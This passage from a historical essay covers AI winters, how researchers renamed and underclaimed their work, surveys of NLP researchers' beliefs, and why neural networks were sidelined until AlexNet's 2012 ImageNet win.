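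For each possible word, such a system can multiply the probability of the recorded sound if the speaker said that word by the probability of that word given the previous one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the previous word was "federal" and that the sound has a probability of 0.6 if the speaker said "statue" and 0.4 if the speaker said "statute". In a large collection of text, "statute" follows "federal" 2 percent of the time and "statue" only 0.001 percent of the time. The products are 0.008 for "statute" and 0.000006 for "statue", so the program chooses "statute" even though the sound matched "statue" slightly better. IBM's method, a hidden Markov model, applied this kind of reasoning to sequences of words.

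The method needed a huge amount of text, which was hard to find before the web. IBM's best source was a 100-million-word collection of legal documents that it had transcribed while defending itself in an antitrust case. By 1984 its system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. In the late 1980s IBM applied its statistics to translation, which American funders had abandoned after ALPAC, with results that Haigh calls equally spectacular. By about 1992 statistical parsing had displaced hand-written grammar rules in mainstream language research. Computing also became much cheaper, and by the end of the 1990s people could dictate to an ordinary home computer.

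Early AI programs reasoned with statements that were either true or false. Some expert systems attached a degree of confidence to their conclusions, but calculated it by arbitrary rules. In the mid-1980s Judea Pearl developed Bayesian networks, which represent facts as points joined by arrows and store how probable each fact is given the facts that directly influence it. When a program using the network receives new information, it updates all the probabilities together.

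As a simple example, suppose a car fails to start whenever its battery is flat or its fuel tank is empty, and only then. If each fault independently has a 10 percent chance, the chance of failure is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 percent. When the car fails to start, the chance of a flat battery rises from 10 percent to 0.10 / 0.19, about 53 percent. If the driver then finds the tank empty, that chance drops back to 10 percent, because the empty tank already explains the failure. A separate rule such as "if the car won't start, suspect the battery" provides no way to withdraw the suspicion.

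The arrows also greatly reduce the number of probabilities needed. Thirty yes-or-no facts can combine in about a billion ways, and a full table would need a probability for each. If every fact depends directly on at most three others, 240 probabilities are enough. Pearl published the theory as a book in 1988, when the commercial market for AI was collapsing. The AI researcher Stuart Russell later said that leading figures from both the symbolic and neural-network camps adopted a probabilistic approach within a few years. Russell had a reason to favor this account, since he co-wrote the textbook that spread the approach, but the book did become the standard undergraduate text after 1995.

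Neural networks, which the AI textbooks of the 1980s had left out, succeeded at reading handwriting. Researchers at Bell Labs began in the mid-1980s with digits, which were manageable because there are only ten, though people write them in many styles. The US Postal Service wanted machines to read ZIP codes and supplied training examples. After successful field trials, NCR used the Bell Labs technology in its commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996, while attendance at AI conferences was still falling.

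IBM paid for speech research because it wanted new uses for its mainframes, and Bell Labs had a large company behind it. Sponsors had cut their funding for "artificial intelligence", but IBM did not classify Jelinek's project as AI, although ARPA had classified its own speech research that way. A total of AI budgets in 1990 would therefore have left out one of the most productive language projects in the world. Cancelled programmes could also produce useful work. DARPA's abandoned land-vehicle project had paid for research at Carnegie Mellon that became a foundation for later self-driving vehicles.

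Prizes were no better as a guide. No Turing Award went to AI between 1995 and 2010, and Pearl received his in 2011, 23 years after his book. More generous funding might have brought all these advances sooner, though there is no way to test that. But an investor who judged the technology by AI's budgets and conference attendance would have thought it was stagnating for most of the 1990s, and would have been too optimistic in the early 1980s, when money was pouring into expert systems.

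## How the memory of winter changed what researchers say

By the end of the slump, much productive research was no longer called "AI". One explanation is that the slump changed how researchers talked about their work. They blamed the lost funding on bold claims, so those who spoke cautiously did better in their careers, and projects dropped the name "AI". When a renamed project succeeded, people credited another field. Anyone who looked up AI's record found a run of failures and expected more, so the next take-off came as a surprise.

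The explanation needs each of these things to have happened, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### Blame and caution

Yann LeCun, who helped build the Bell Labs cheque reader and later directed AI research at Facebook, told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that AI had gone through several winters "because people claimed things they couldn't deliver." Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* repeats his remark and recommends hard work and "calculated silence" as the only way to prevent another winter.

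A retired researcher who had been in the audience for Lighthill's televised debate with his critics gave Galanos a kinder account. He said the founders had made their predictions out of excitement and learned how little they understood only when they tried to program a skill such as vision. If he is right, a rule against bold claims would not have helped much, because the researchers believed what they wrote in their grant applications.

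Researchers later seem to have become more careful. In 1991 Rodney Brooks, who built robots at MIT, complained that nobody talked about replicating the full range of human intelligence any more. "Instead we see a retreat into specialized subproblems," he wrote, as quoted by Haigh in Communications of the ACM. Between 2017 and 2019, a roboticist told Galanos that most people in AI had no grand vision for it and hoped "to do something useful and incremental." A specialist in autonomous vehicles said he would prefer his colleagues not to make wild promises when they didn't have to.

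But researchers can also be cautious because their problems are hard. The roboticist who thought a robot that could help around the house was nowhere in sight may have been giving her honest opinion. The interviews also don't show that caution helped anyone's career. Several of the same interviewees said grants went to people who promised more, so the claim about careers is the weakest part of the explanation.

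### Dropping the name "AI"

The renaming is much better documented. When Britain began funding AI again in the 1980s through the Alvey programme, it paid for "intelligent knowledge-based systems". A researcher involved told Galanos that the organisers avoided the term "AI" because the field had not yet recovered from the Lighthill report. AI researchers hated the new name, he said, "but we still took the money." Galanos thinks the name protected Alvey afterwards, since few people counted the programme among AI's broken promises.

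Companies did the same after the expert-systems bust. In the 1980s, people used "expert system" for almost any program that automated a complicated process by applying rules. Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that the same basic idea was called "business logic" in the 1990s. Students noticed the change too. One of Galanos's interviewees, who finished a master's degree in 2000, could choose whether her certificate would say "artificial intelligence" or "informatics". She chose "informatics", partly because "AI" sounded old-fashioned and partly because "informatics" was familiar from Germany.

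Neural networks are the most important case, because they produced the take-off after 2012. According to Communications of the ACM, until recently their developers were more likely to promote them as machine learning, deep learning or big data than as AI. Haigh says this was because the winter had stigmatised the term, and because believers in symbolic AI dominated the main AI societies, so neural-network specialists felt more comfortable elsewhere. These specialists had their own conference from 1987, and by the 2010s it was much larger than the main American AI meeting. When Michael Wooldridge chaired the leading European AI conference in 2011, he invited machine-learning specialists to join its programme committee, but few were interested.

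Only the first of Haigh's reasons concerns the winter. The specialists started their conference in the year the slump is usually said to have begun, which is early for a reaction to it. They might have left anyway, because the AI textbooks of the time ignored their work.

Popular Science cites a University of Washington history of computing, according to which AI programmes hid behind names such as "informatics" and "machine learning" to keep their funding. The Alvey story fits this account. "Machine learning" fits it less well, since many researchers already defined their work that way in the 1950s and 1960s, before the first AI winter. Some groups also kept the old name. A man who took a master's degree in AI in the early 1990s told Galanos that he had not noticed a winter.

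### The AI effect

The AI effect is the habit of no longer calling something AI once it works. One of Galanos's interviewees, a professor, gave expert systems as an example. He said they are used all over the place, but people are so accustomed to them that they no longer notice.

Renaming successful projects can make AI's record look worse than it was. Suppose ten projects begin under the name "AI" and four succeed. The owners of three successful projects then rename them, but nobody has a reason to rename the failures. A historian who searches for "AI" ten years later finds seven projects and one success. The success rate appears to be 14 percent instead of 40 percent, even though nobody lied.

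No one has counted real projects this way, so the size of the distortion is unknown. The effect weakens, and can reverse, when "AI" is in fashion. IBM had not classed its speech research as AI, but it advertised Watson, the program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, as AI. In the late 2010s a construction engineer told Galanos that reviewers would reject a proposal for "traditional machine learning" because it did not promise AI. A historian who trusted the label would therefore undercount AI's successes in the 1990s and overcount them in the 2010s.

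Renaming fooled outsiders more than the people who did it. An engineer who maintained "business logic" knew what the program did. Explaining why specialists were also surprised would require showing that they underrated systems in their own field.

### Underclaiming

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Samuel Bowman of New York University argued that many researchers in his field underclaimed. He worked in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. He used "underclaiming" for scholarly statements that imply the best systems are much less capable than they are.

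His first example was a 2017 paper by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who tested programs that read a passage and answer questions about it. Jia and Liang automatically added misleading text to the passages, which fooled the programs but not people. The best program they studied scored 81 out of 100 on the ordinary test and 39 on the harder of two altered versions. By 2019 a newer model scored 89 and 69. But papers published in 2020 still cited the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems". The newer model scored 20 points lower on the altered test than on the ordinary one, so these papers were right that a weakness existed, but they made it seem larger than it was.

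Bowman also randomly sampled ten language model analysis papers from a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and five examined only BERT, a Google model from 2018. The median gap between a model's release and its analysis was nearly three years. Careful analysis takes time, but the age of the model could change the conclusion completely. On a test that requires common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, BERT scored slightly worse than chance, while a newer model called DeBERTa scored 96 percent. Researchers could have run most of their BERT experiments on DeBERTa with hardly any changes.

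Some of the tests were themselves misleading. To build an "adversarial" test set, people try questions on a system and keep the ones it gets wrong. That system then scores zero on the set, however good it is, and similar systems also do badly. Bowman points out that one could build such a set against a careful person, since people often disagree about the right answer. He found papers that reported scores on these sets as if they measured ability, without mentioning how the questions had been chosen.

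These examples show that underclaiming happened in respectable papers, but not how common it was. Bowman picked most of them himself, ten papers is a small sample, and he stressed that hype remained a problem. His explanation also has little to do with AI winters. He thought researchers were reacting to the hype around them and to benchmarks on which impressive scores had often led to disappointment. Reviewers also challenged exaggerated claims of success more readily than exaggerated claims of failure. He proposed that anyone who reports a failure should say which model failed, whether much better ones exist, and whether the test was designed to trick it.

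### What language researchers thought their colleagues believed

If fear of another winter had silenced researchers, many would have been privately optimistic while believing their colleagues were sceptical. Social scientists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group misjudge what the others believe. Detecting it requires asking people both what they think and what they expect others to think.

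*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), which Bowman co-authored, surveyed researchers in natural language processing in May and June 2022, about six months before the release of ChatGPT. It analysed answers from 327 people who had published at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5 percent of those eligible. Nearly three quarters worked at universities. Americans were overrepresented, and Twitter users probably were too, since more than a third of the respondents had heard about the survey there.

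Researchers still remembered the AI winters. The survey defined an "NLP winter" as a fall of at least half in funding and job opportunities from their peak. Thirty percent of respondents expected one within ten years, though only 7 percent agreed without reservation. Sixty-two percent expected one within thirty years. Michael and colleagues warn against reading too much into these figures, because respondents could expect a winter for different reasons. Some might expect progress to stall, a few rich companies to take over the research, or NLP to merge with the rest of AI and no longer be funded separately.

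The respondents also guessed how many of their colleagues would agree with each statement.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| A model trained only on text could in some sense understand language | 51% | 49% |
| Most recent work on explainable models is on the wrong track | 50% | 36% |
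| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| NLP should draw more on other sciences | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |

Respondents' largest error in the survey was about scaling, which means training bigger models on more data with more computing power. They thought almost half of their colleagues believed scaling would be enough, when only about one in six did. Fear of another winter would predict the opposite error, with respondents underestimating how many of their colleagues believed in scaling.

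Part of the error may come from the answer format. Respondents chose among five ranges, from 0–20 percent to 80–100 percent, and people with no idea will tend to choose the middle one. That pulls the average guess towards 50 percent and creates a gap wherever real opinion is lopsided. The format can't explain all of the error, though. Half of the respondents thought that solving some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, but the average guess was at least 12 points lower, and so further from the middle. Respondents seem to have believed their colleagues were keener on scale and less interested in linguistics than they were, possibly because enthusiasts for large models were louder.

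The statement about scaling was also extreme. Someone could expect astonishing progress from larger models within three years and still deny that existing techniques would ever solve practically every important problem. On a milder question, 57 percent agreed that recent large models were significant steps towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). Respondents could define AGI for themselves, but it usually means AI able to match people at most kinds of intellectual work. Respondents also guessed how many would agree, and their guesses were close to the truth. So there was a good deal of optimism about large models in 2022, and respondents knew about it.

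The survey is consistent with only one version of the winter explanation, in which past disappointments changed what researchers believed as well as what they said, so they had no private optimism to hide. Testing that version would require evidence about how people formed their beliefs, which a survey taken at one moment can't provide.

### A survey with the opposite error

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, found an error in the direction the winter explanation predicts, though on a very different subject. In February and March 2025, they asked 67 experts how likely it was that "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience, would exist by 2040. The experts then guessed the median answer of others in their own field. The 18 experts in AI research and policy guessed 32 percent on average, but their median answer was 50 percent. A gap that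 large is unlikely to have arisen by chance.

Caviola and Saad suggest that professional pressure may discourage people from saying they expect digital minds soon, which makes the view seem rarer than it is. They also offer a more mundane explanation. They recruited partly through groups interested in the subject, so their sample probably contained a larger share of believers than the profession does. Respondents who pictured a typical colleague would then have guessed too low for the sample, even if they understood their profession well. The seven professional forecasters guessed too high, at about 30 percent when their median was 15.

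Even if pressure explains the result, it may not come from the AI winters. Machine consciousness is always an awkward subject for a scientist to raise, and a person can have strong views about it without expecting AI to advance quickly, or vice versa.

### Open doubt in 2025

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which hosted the panel on a possible AI winter at its 1984 meeting, published a report on the future of the field. The association's outgoing president, Francesca Rossi, led it, according to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025). The Decoder reports that 24 experienced researchers examined 17 topics and 475 people answered a survey for the report. About two thirds of the respondents worked at universities, and just over half were in North America.

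TechSpot reports that 76 percent of the researchers surveyed thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that adding computing power and data to current models would lead to AGI. They said this while companies were spending billions on that approach. Like the sceptics of 2022, they held the view that would be safest if another winter came, but they may have held it because they thought it was true. Their answers are also weak evidence of how fast they expected AI to progress, because a researcher who thinks AGI will require a new idea can still expect current methods to improve very quickly.

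The report's chapter on perception and reality draws on Gartner's hype cycle. In November 2024 Gartner estimated that hype about generative AI, which produces text and images, had just passed its peak. Rodney Brooks chaired the chapter, according to Gizmodo. Brooks, who complained in 1991 that his colleagues had given up on ambitious goals, was examining in 2025 whether expectations had run ahead of the technology. These concerns are compatible, because a researcher can want the field to attempt more and also want it to claim less.

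### The certainty trough

Researchers might be cautious even in a field that had never had a winter. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how people judged the accuracy of nuclear missiles and found that their doubts depended on how close they were to the work. The people who designed and tested the guidance systems had doubts because they knew how many assumptions lay behind each figure. Programme managers and others who were committed to the missiles but did not build them were much more confident. Critics of the missiles and supporters of rival weapons also had strong doubts. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the work is therefore high at both ends and low in the middle, and MacKenzie called the dip the certainty trough.

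Galanos sees the same pattern in deep learning. The construction engineer told him that even the scientists behind these methods "don't quite fully understand how these things work really well." If the scientists are cautious for that reason, the winters aren't needed to explain their caution. Missile guidance designers also had doubts, though their field had been through nothing like an AI winter.

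It is unclear where the NLP researchers of 2022 belong on MacKenzie's curve. They were experts, but most worked at universities, while private companies trained the largest models. Some of their scepticism may have come from building systems and knowing how they fail, and some from rivalry. Michael and colleagues found that respondents who thought the field focused too much on scale also tended to think private firms had too much influence. This was the strongest link between questions from different parts of the survey. The correlation can't show which opinion came first, but one would expect it among people watching another group's method succeed.

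The certainty trough is about how well people think a technology works now. The people who build a technology may see how to fix the faults they find in it, so they won't necessarily underestimate how fast it will improve.

### Whether overclaiming paid better all along

The strongest evidence against the whole explanation comes from how researchers get money. The roboticist who described her colleagues' modest aims also told Galanos that researchers "have to overpromise or they don't get funded." She gave the example of a psychologist who wanted to use a small desktop robot to help autistic children in schools. His colleagues warned him not to promise speech recognition, because it did not yet work on children's voices. But he had to compete with six other applicants within the university, and the social scientists reviewing the applications would not put his project forward unless he promised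 that children could talk to the robot.

Other interviewees described the same pressure. One said he had to be "kind of bullish" about the impact of his research because the research council, in turn, had to show results to the government. Another thought that paying for promises mostly "produces better promises", and wanted funders to reward institutions for good research they had already done.

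An entrepreneur with a doctorate in AI remembered when the label was a handicap. In 2007 and 2008 he found it very hard to interest wealthy investors in a fund run by AI. Ten years later, he said, anyone with AI in a business plan could get money "at the drop of a hat", though he admitted he was exaggerating. His story suggests that the stigma around AI lasted until investment returned and then vanished quickly. But investors had an obvious reason to refuse a new kind of fund in 2008, when the financial system was close to collapse.

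Researchers can also overclaim and underclaim in the same paper. Bowman notes that overclaiming usually concerns an author's own method, while underclaiming often concerns existing methods. An author who proposes a new method needs to show a problem with the existing ones. In one of his examples, the authors cited an argument that no system can learn meaning from text alone to justify a new way of training systems on text. If this kind of competition causes most underclaiming, then underclaiming would appear in any crowded field, regardless of its funding history.

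Comparing researchers' grant proposals with their private forecasts from the same time could separate the two accounts. The forecasts should be bolder if fear of another winter held researchers back, while the proposals should be bolder if overclaiming was better rewarded. The interviews favour the second result, but researchers' later memories of exaggerating are poor evidence of what they believed when they applied.

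Another test is to compare researchers of different ages. If memory of a winter causes the caution, a researcher who lost a grant in 1988 should speak more cautiously about equally good systems than a colleague who started in 2015. If the caution comes from building things, the two should sound much alike. The 2022 survey asked respondents when they had published their first research in NLP, but only a fifth gave a year before 2009, and the earliest was 1985. By the time anyone asked these questions systematically, few of the respondents had worked through a winter.

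## Why most of the field overlooked neural networks until 2012

Neural networks, the method behind the take-off of 2012, are older than the name "artificial intelligence". In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a simplified neuron that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, used such units to build an image-recognition machine, the Mark I Perceptron. It had 400 light sensors, 512 intermediate units and eight outputs. Rosenblatt showed it examples, and when it gave a wrong answer, electric motors turned dials that changed the weights.

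The US Navy paid for the work and helped to publicise it. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) quotes a July 1958 New York Times report that the finished machine, due in about a year, should be able to "perceive, recognize and identify its surroundings" without human training.

Marvin Minsky of MIT had built a neural network as a student in 1951. By the 1960s, he and his colleague Seymour Papert thought perceptrons were a waste of research money, and they set out to prove what the machines could not do. They published the results in a 1969 book, *Perceptrons*.

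### Why one layer of weights is not enough

The best-known limit concerns the "exclusive or" function, XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and otherwise 0. Suppose a single unit has weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and a threshold *t*, and outputs 1 when its weighted total is greater than *t*. To compute XOR, it must satisfy four conditions:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ *t*.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so *w*₁ > *t*.
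- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so *w*₂ > *t*.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t*.

If both weights are greater than *t*, their sum is greater than 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so the sum is also greater than *t*. That contradicts the last condition, so no weights work and no amount of training can find them.

Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, describes a network that solves the problem by adding one "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output. The hidden unit fires only when both inputs are 1, and its connection to the output has a weight of −2. Each input also connects directly to the output with a weight of 1, and the output's threshold is 0.5.

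| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total at the output | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

Researchers already knew in the early 1960s that hidden units could do this, but they lacked a good way to train them. When the output was wrong, a simple rule could correct the weights leading directly into it. Nobody had a satisfactory rule for the weights further back.

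Minsky and Papert's theorems covered machines larger than the Mark I, in which each intermediate unit had fixed connections to at most 40 of the 400 sensors. Minsky and Papert asked what a machine could recognise by adding up the weighted outputs of units that each receive only part of an image. They proved that such a machine can't tell whether the number of lit points is odd or even unless at least one unit receives every point. They also proved that, to tell whether the lit points form a single connected object, some units must receive more points as the image grows, reaching many hundreds on a 100-by-100 grid.

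One of Minsky and Papert's proofs about connectedness uses much the same arithmetic as XOR. They drew four long figures that differed only at their ends, which were too far apart for any one unit to cover both. The original figure is in separate pieces. Changing either end joins them, but changing both ends leaves the figure in pieces again. Suppose the machine outputs "connected" when its total is above zero. The total is *T* for the original figure, changing the left end adds *a*, and changing the right end adds *b*. For the machine to be right about the first three figures, *T* must be zero or less, and *T* + *a* and *T* + *b* must both be above zero. Because no unit covers both ends, changing both gives a total of *T* + *a* + *b*. This equals (*T* + *a*) + (*T* + *b*) − *T*, which is also above zero, so the machine wrongly outputs "connected".

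An ordinary computer program can solve both problems by working through the points one at a time. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people could not solve them at a glance either. Nobody can tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. His reply defended the perceptron well as a model of human perception, but it did little to reassure people who wanted a useful machine.

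### How a limited proof became a general verdict

Minsky and Papert's proofs applied to machines with one layer of adjustable weights. For machines with more layers, they offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they called testing that judgement an important research problem. Many AI researchers nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end.

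Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that this reading prevailed because symbolic AI was becoming established, with its own funding and authority. His 1991 thesis, which draws on interviews with participants, shows that few people were left to object. Bernard Widrow, who had led one of the main groups, had moved into signal processing in the mid-1960s. The group at SRI had run out of money for neural networks in 1966 and turned to robotics. Its leader, Charles Rosen, recalled that selling the robot project to ARPA took up to two years, because some of the people he had to persuade disliked perceptrons.

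Rosenblatt was still working on perceptrons, but he could not get funding for a large project. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research, Rosenblatt's main sponsor, told Olazaran that his office had $40,000 or $50,000 to offer, while ARPA could spend hundreds of thousands or even millions. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book appeared, so the book can't have caused that failure. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

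Olazaran concludes that nothing in the mathematics compelled researchers to abandon the whole approach. He is right about the logic. But his school of sociology treats the winning side's technical superiority as a result of the dispute, never as its cause, so he was always likely to stress the social reasons. His own evidence includes a technical reason too, since the main groups had all struggled to train networks with several layers and two of them had given up before 1969. Pessimism was reasonable at that point, even though the book had not proved it correct.

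Minsky and Papert's accounts of their book changed as interest in neural networks revived. In a 1981 profile, Minsky said there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and "our book put a stop to those." In *One AI or Many?* (1988), written after neural networks had returned to fashion, Papert admitted to "some hostility" but said that more than half the book was favourable to perceptrons. He argued that because the field was looking for one mechanism that would explain all intelligence, people read a careful account of what a machine can't do as a judgement that it is worthless.

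### Definitions, textbooks and jobs

The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop listed "neuron nets" among its topics, but by the 1970s most people in the field used "artificial intelligence" to mean only symbolic work. John McCarthy, who coined the term, later said he had partly wanted to get away from cybernetics, the study of feedback in machines and animals, where neural network research had begun. Funding also favored symbolic work. Cardon and colleagues cite an estimate that the symbolic groups at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75 percent of the AI research funding that ARPA and the Air Force granted between 1964 and 1974.

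The exclusion of neural networks then became an argument for excluding them. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon counted "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" among the evidence that intelligence depends on manipulating symbols. This absence was poor evidence because neural networks, a competing approach, had lost their funding.

Students had little chance of learning about neural networks. Patrick Winston's 1977 textbook, the most widely adopted of its time, never mentioned them, although Winston specialised in learning and vision. Elaine Rich's rival textbook of 1983 had only two sentences on them. Communications of the ACM quotes her explanation that of the many attempts to build learning programs from random networks, "none of them have met with any degree of success." Her claim was harsh, but little in the AI literature contradicted it. Widrow was successfully using a learning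 rule from his neural-network research in antennas and telephone systems, but that counted as signal processing rather than AI.

There is less evidence about hiring. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the new definition led most computer science departments to drop neural networks, but he doesn't count the posts. The careers he describes fit his claim. David Rumelhart, a leader of the 1980s revival, worked in a psychology department, and the specialists at Manchester had trained in electrical engineering and physics. Geoffrey Hinton, who had studied psychology and AI, did get a post at Carnegie Mellon, one of the centres of symbolic AI. He left for Toronto partly because he objected to American computer scientists working on President Reagan's "Star Wars" missile defence programme.

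In 1979 Hinton and James Anderson organised a meeting in California that led to a research group of biologists, physicists and computer scientists. They called their approach "parallel distributed processing" because "connectionism", the usual name for neural-network research, had a bad reputation.

### Backpropagation

In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper in *Nature* on how to train hidden units. The method, backpropagation, calculates how much a small change in each weight would alter the error, then adjusts all the weights to reduce it.

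A very simple network might have one input, one hidden unit and one output in a chain, with each unit passing on its weighted input. If the input is 1 and the weights are 0.5 and 2, the output is 1 × 0.5 × 2 = 1. The right answer is 2. Raising the first weight by 0.1 would raise the output by 0.2, while raising the second by 0.1 would raise it by only 0.05. The first weight has four times as much influence, so it gets a correction four times as large. If the program raises the first weight by 0.2 and the second by 0.05, the output becomes 0.7 × 2.05 = 1.435, and the error falls from 1 to 0.565.

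In a large network, the program starts at the output and works backwards, using its results for each layer to calculate the influence of the weights in the layer before. It repeats this with many examples. The units in a real network also pass their totals through a curve, because without one the extra layers would add nothing. The curve has to be fairly smooth. Rosenblatt's units either fired or didn't, so a small change in a weight usually had no effect on the output and didn't show whether to raise or lower the weight.

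Cardon and colleagues list versions of the idea from before 1986, by Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970, Paul Werbos in 1974 and Yann LeCun in 1985. The essential mathematics therefore existed about a year after Minsky and Papert called learning in many layers an open problem. If more people had been looking for an answer, they might have recognised it sooner.

Papert was unimpressed by the first demonstrations. One network had needed 2,232 rounds of training to learn XOR, which any programmer could write in a line. He warned that the new theories rested on toy problems, with no analysis showing that the networks would still perform well at a realistic size, and he expected the networks to scale very badly.

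### A second exclusion

Neural networks were respectable again by the mid-1990s. Haigh, who studied at Manchester, recalls that the university added them to its main second-year AI course the year after he took it. One of the 27 chapters in the new standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig covered them.

Citations show a similar pattern. Cardon and colleagues compared about 106,000 publications on neural networks with 66,000 on symbolic AI, and found that neural networks clearly dominated from the mid-1990s. This seems to contradict the idea that the field ignored them until 2012, but the comparison leaves out the method that replaced neural networks in machine learning. They also collected the publications in 2018, so papers written after 2012 may have inflated the apparent importance of neural-network research from the 1990s.

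The support vector machine (SVM), which appeared in 1992, replaced neural networks. In its simplest form, an SVM separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Finding that boundary is a "convex" problem, which is like finding the bottom of a bowl. A program that keeps going downhill will reach the lowest point. Training a neural network is like going downhill in a mountain range, where the program can stop in a high valley. SVMs also did very well on small datasets.

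Reviewers now had a principled reason to reject neural network papers. A French pioneer of neural networks told Cardon and colleagues that SVM supporters objected to his group's papers because networks were not convex. A computer vision researcher said that until 2010 nobody could publish a paper on neural networks, and that colleagues avoided having lunch with LeCun when he visited their laboratory. He was exaggerating, since some papers did appear, but Cardon and colleagues report that conferences refused such papers between 1995 and 2007.

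In 2007 even NIPS, the conference that neural-network specialists had started twenty years earlier, rejected papers from Hinton, LeCun and their colleague Yoshua Bengio. The group organised its own meeting at a hotel in Vancouver and drove people there. In a talk called "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?", LeCun said that machine learning was suffering from an epidemic of "convexitis" and presented results in which networks beat SVMs.

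Cardon and colleagues say that the group's only support came from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which funds long-term collaborations, but they don't say how much it paid. Their claim is hard to take literally, because the group's three leaders came to hold university posts in Toronto, New York and Montreal, and others, such as Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland, were also working on neural networks. CIFAR probably helped most by keeping a scattered group in contact while reviewers were rejecting its papers.

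### The doubters' case

For much of the fifteen years that journals kept neural networks out, the method often didn't work, so prejudice alone doesn't explain the exclusion. A vision researcher recalled that "nobody could get those machines to work" except about five laboratories in the world. When LeCun showed his laboratory a ten-layer network, researchers there saw no improvement over the previous network. LeCun blamed a shortage of data.

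In 2000, anyone with a few thousand examples and an ordinary computer had good reasons to choose an SVM. It was easier to train than a neural network, had a mathematical guarantee, and often gave better results. A reviewer who rejected a network that lost to an SVM on the usual tests was doing the job properly. Supporters of any failing method can make the same excuse LeCun did.

The doubters had a weaker case after about 2007, when LeCun was showing that neural networks could beat SVMs. In 2009 Hinton began a summer project at Microsoft on turning speech into text. Within months, he and two graduate students had matched a system that the company had worked on for more than a decade, according to the journalist Cade Metz, whom Haigh quotes in Communications of the ACM. Google soon put the method into Android phones. Speech researchers had strong evidence for neural networks about three years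 before most people in computer vision changed their minds.

### The contest of 2012

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs. Entrants in its annual contest trained their programs on about 1.2 million of them, sorted into 1,000 categories. Most entrants used image features that specialists had refined by hand for years. In 2012 Hinton entered with two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. Their program, AlexNet, was a deep convolutional network, a type that LeCun had developed for reading digits. Such a network applies the same small set of weights across the whole image, so once it learns to detect a pattern in one corner, it can detect that pattern anywhere.

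Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reported an error rate of 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. An error meant that the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. The vision researcher interviewed by Cardon and colleagues remembered the rates as 17 percent and 27.03 percent, with the next two entries within 0.7 points of the runner-up. A newcomer had won by about ten points in a contest where the specialists had been competing over fractions of a point.

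He also remembered that in the discussion afterwards, Fei-Fei Li, a leader of the ImageNet project, asked LeCun whether the winning model was fundamentally different from those he had invented in the 1980s. LeCun said they were exactly the same. He was partly boasting, since AlexNet combined several newer techniques. But the central idea was more than twenty years old, and the biggest changes were in the amount of data and computing power.

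The field seems to have switched quickly, though the evidence is indirect. The citation series that Cardon and colleagues compiled ends in 2005, so it doesn't cover the years after the contest. Haigh reports that other neural networks won competitions to screen molecules for possible drugs and to recognise traffic signs, and that a rush of investment followed. By 2024 other publications had cited the AlexNet paper more than 150,000 times. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio received the 2018 Turing Award.

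### Dormant or dead?

AlexNet ran on graphics processors, chips originally developed to draw images for video games. These chips perform many simple calculations at once, as neural networks require. In a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the phrase "hardware lottery" to describe cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

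Hardware had already put neural networks at a disadvantage once. Rosenblatt used motors and dials, but analogue machines were on their way out by 1965, while symbolic programs ran on digital computers that improved every year. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt "lived in the wrong period". But Papert pointed out that the influential demonstrations of the 1980s ran on small computers and could easily have run in 1970, so hardware is only part of the explanation. A shortage of ideas and researchers was probably the bigger obstacle in the 1970s, and a shortage of data and computing power in the 1990s.

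A funder in 2005 could not have determined from Minsky and Papert's theorems or the objection about convexity whether neural networks had stalled temporarily or for good. The theorems did not apply to networks with trained hidden layers. The convexity objection was that training was not guaranteed to find the best solution, but it could still find very good ones.

The funder could have noted that banks were using neural networks to read cheques, but a working product doesn't show that a method will spread to other tasks. Expert systems collapsed even though one of them, DEC's XCON, worked.

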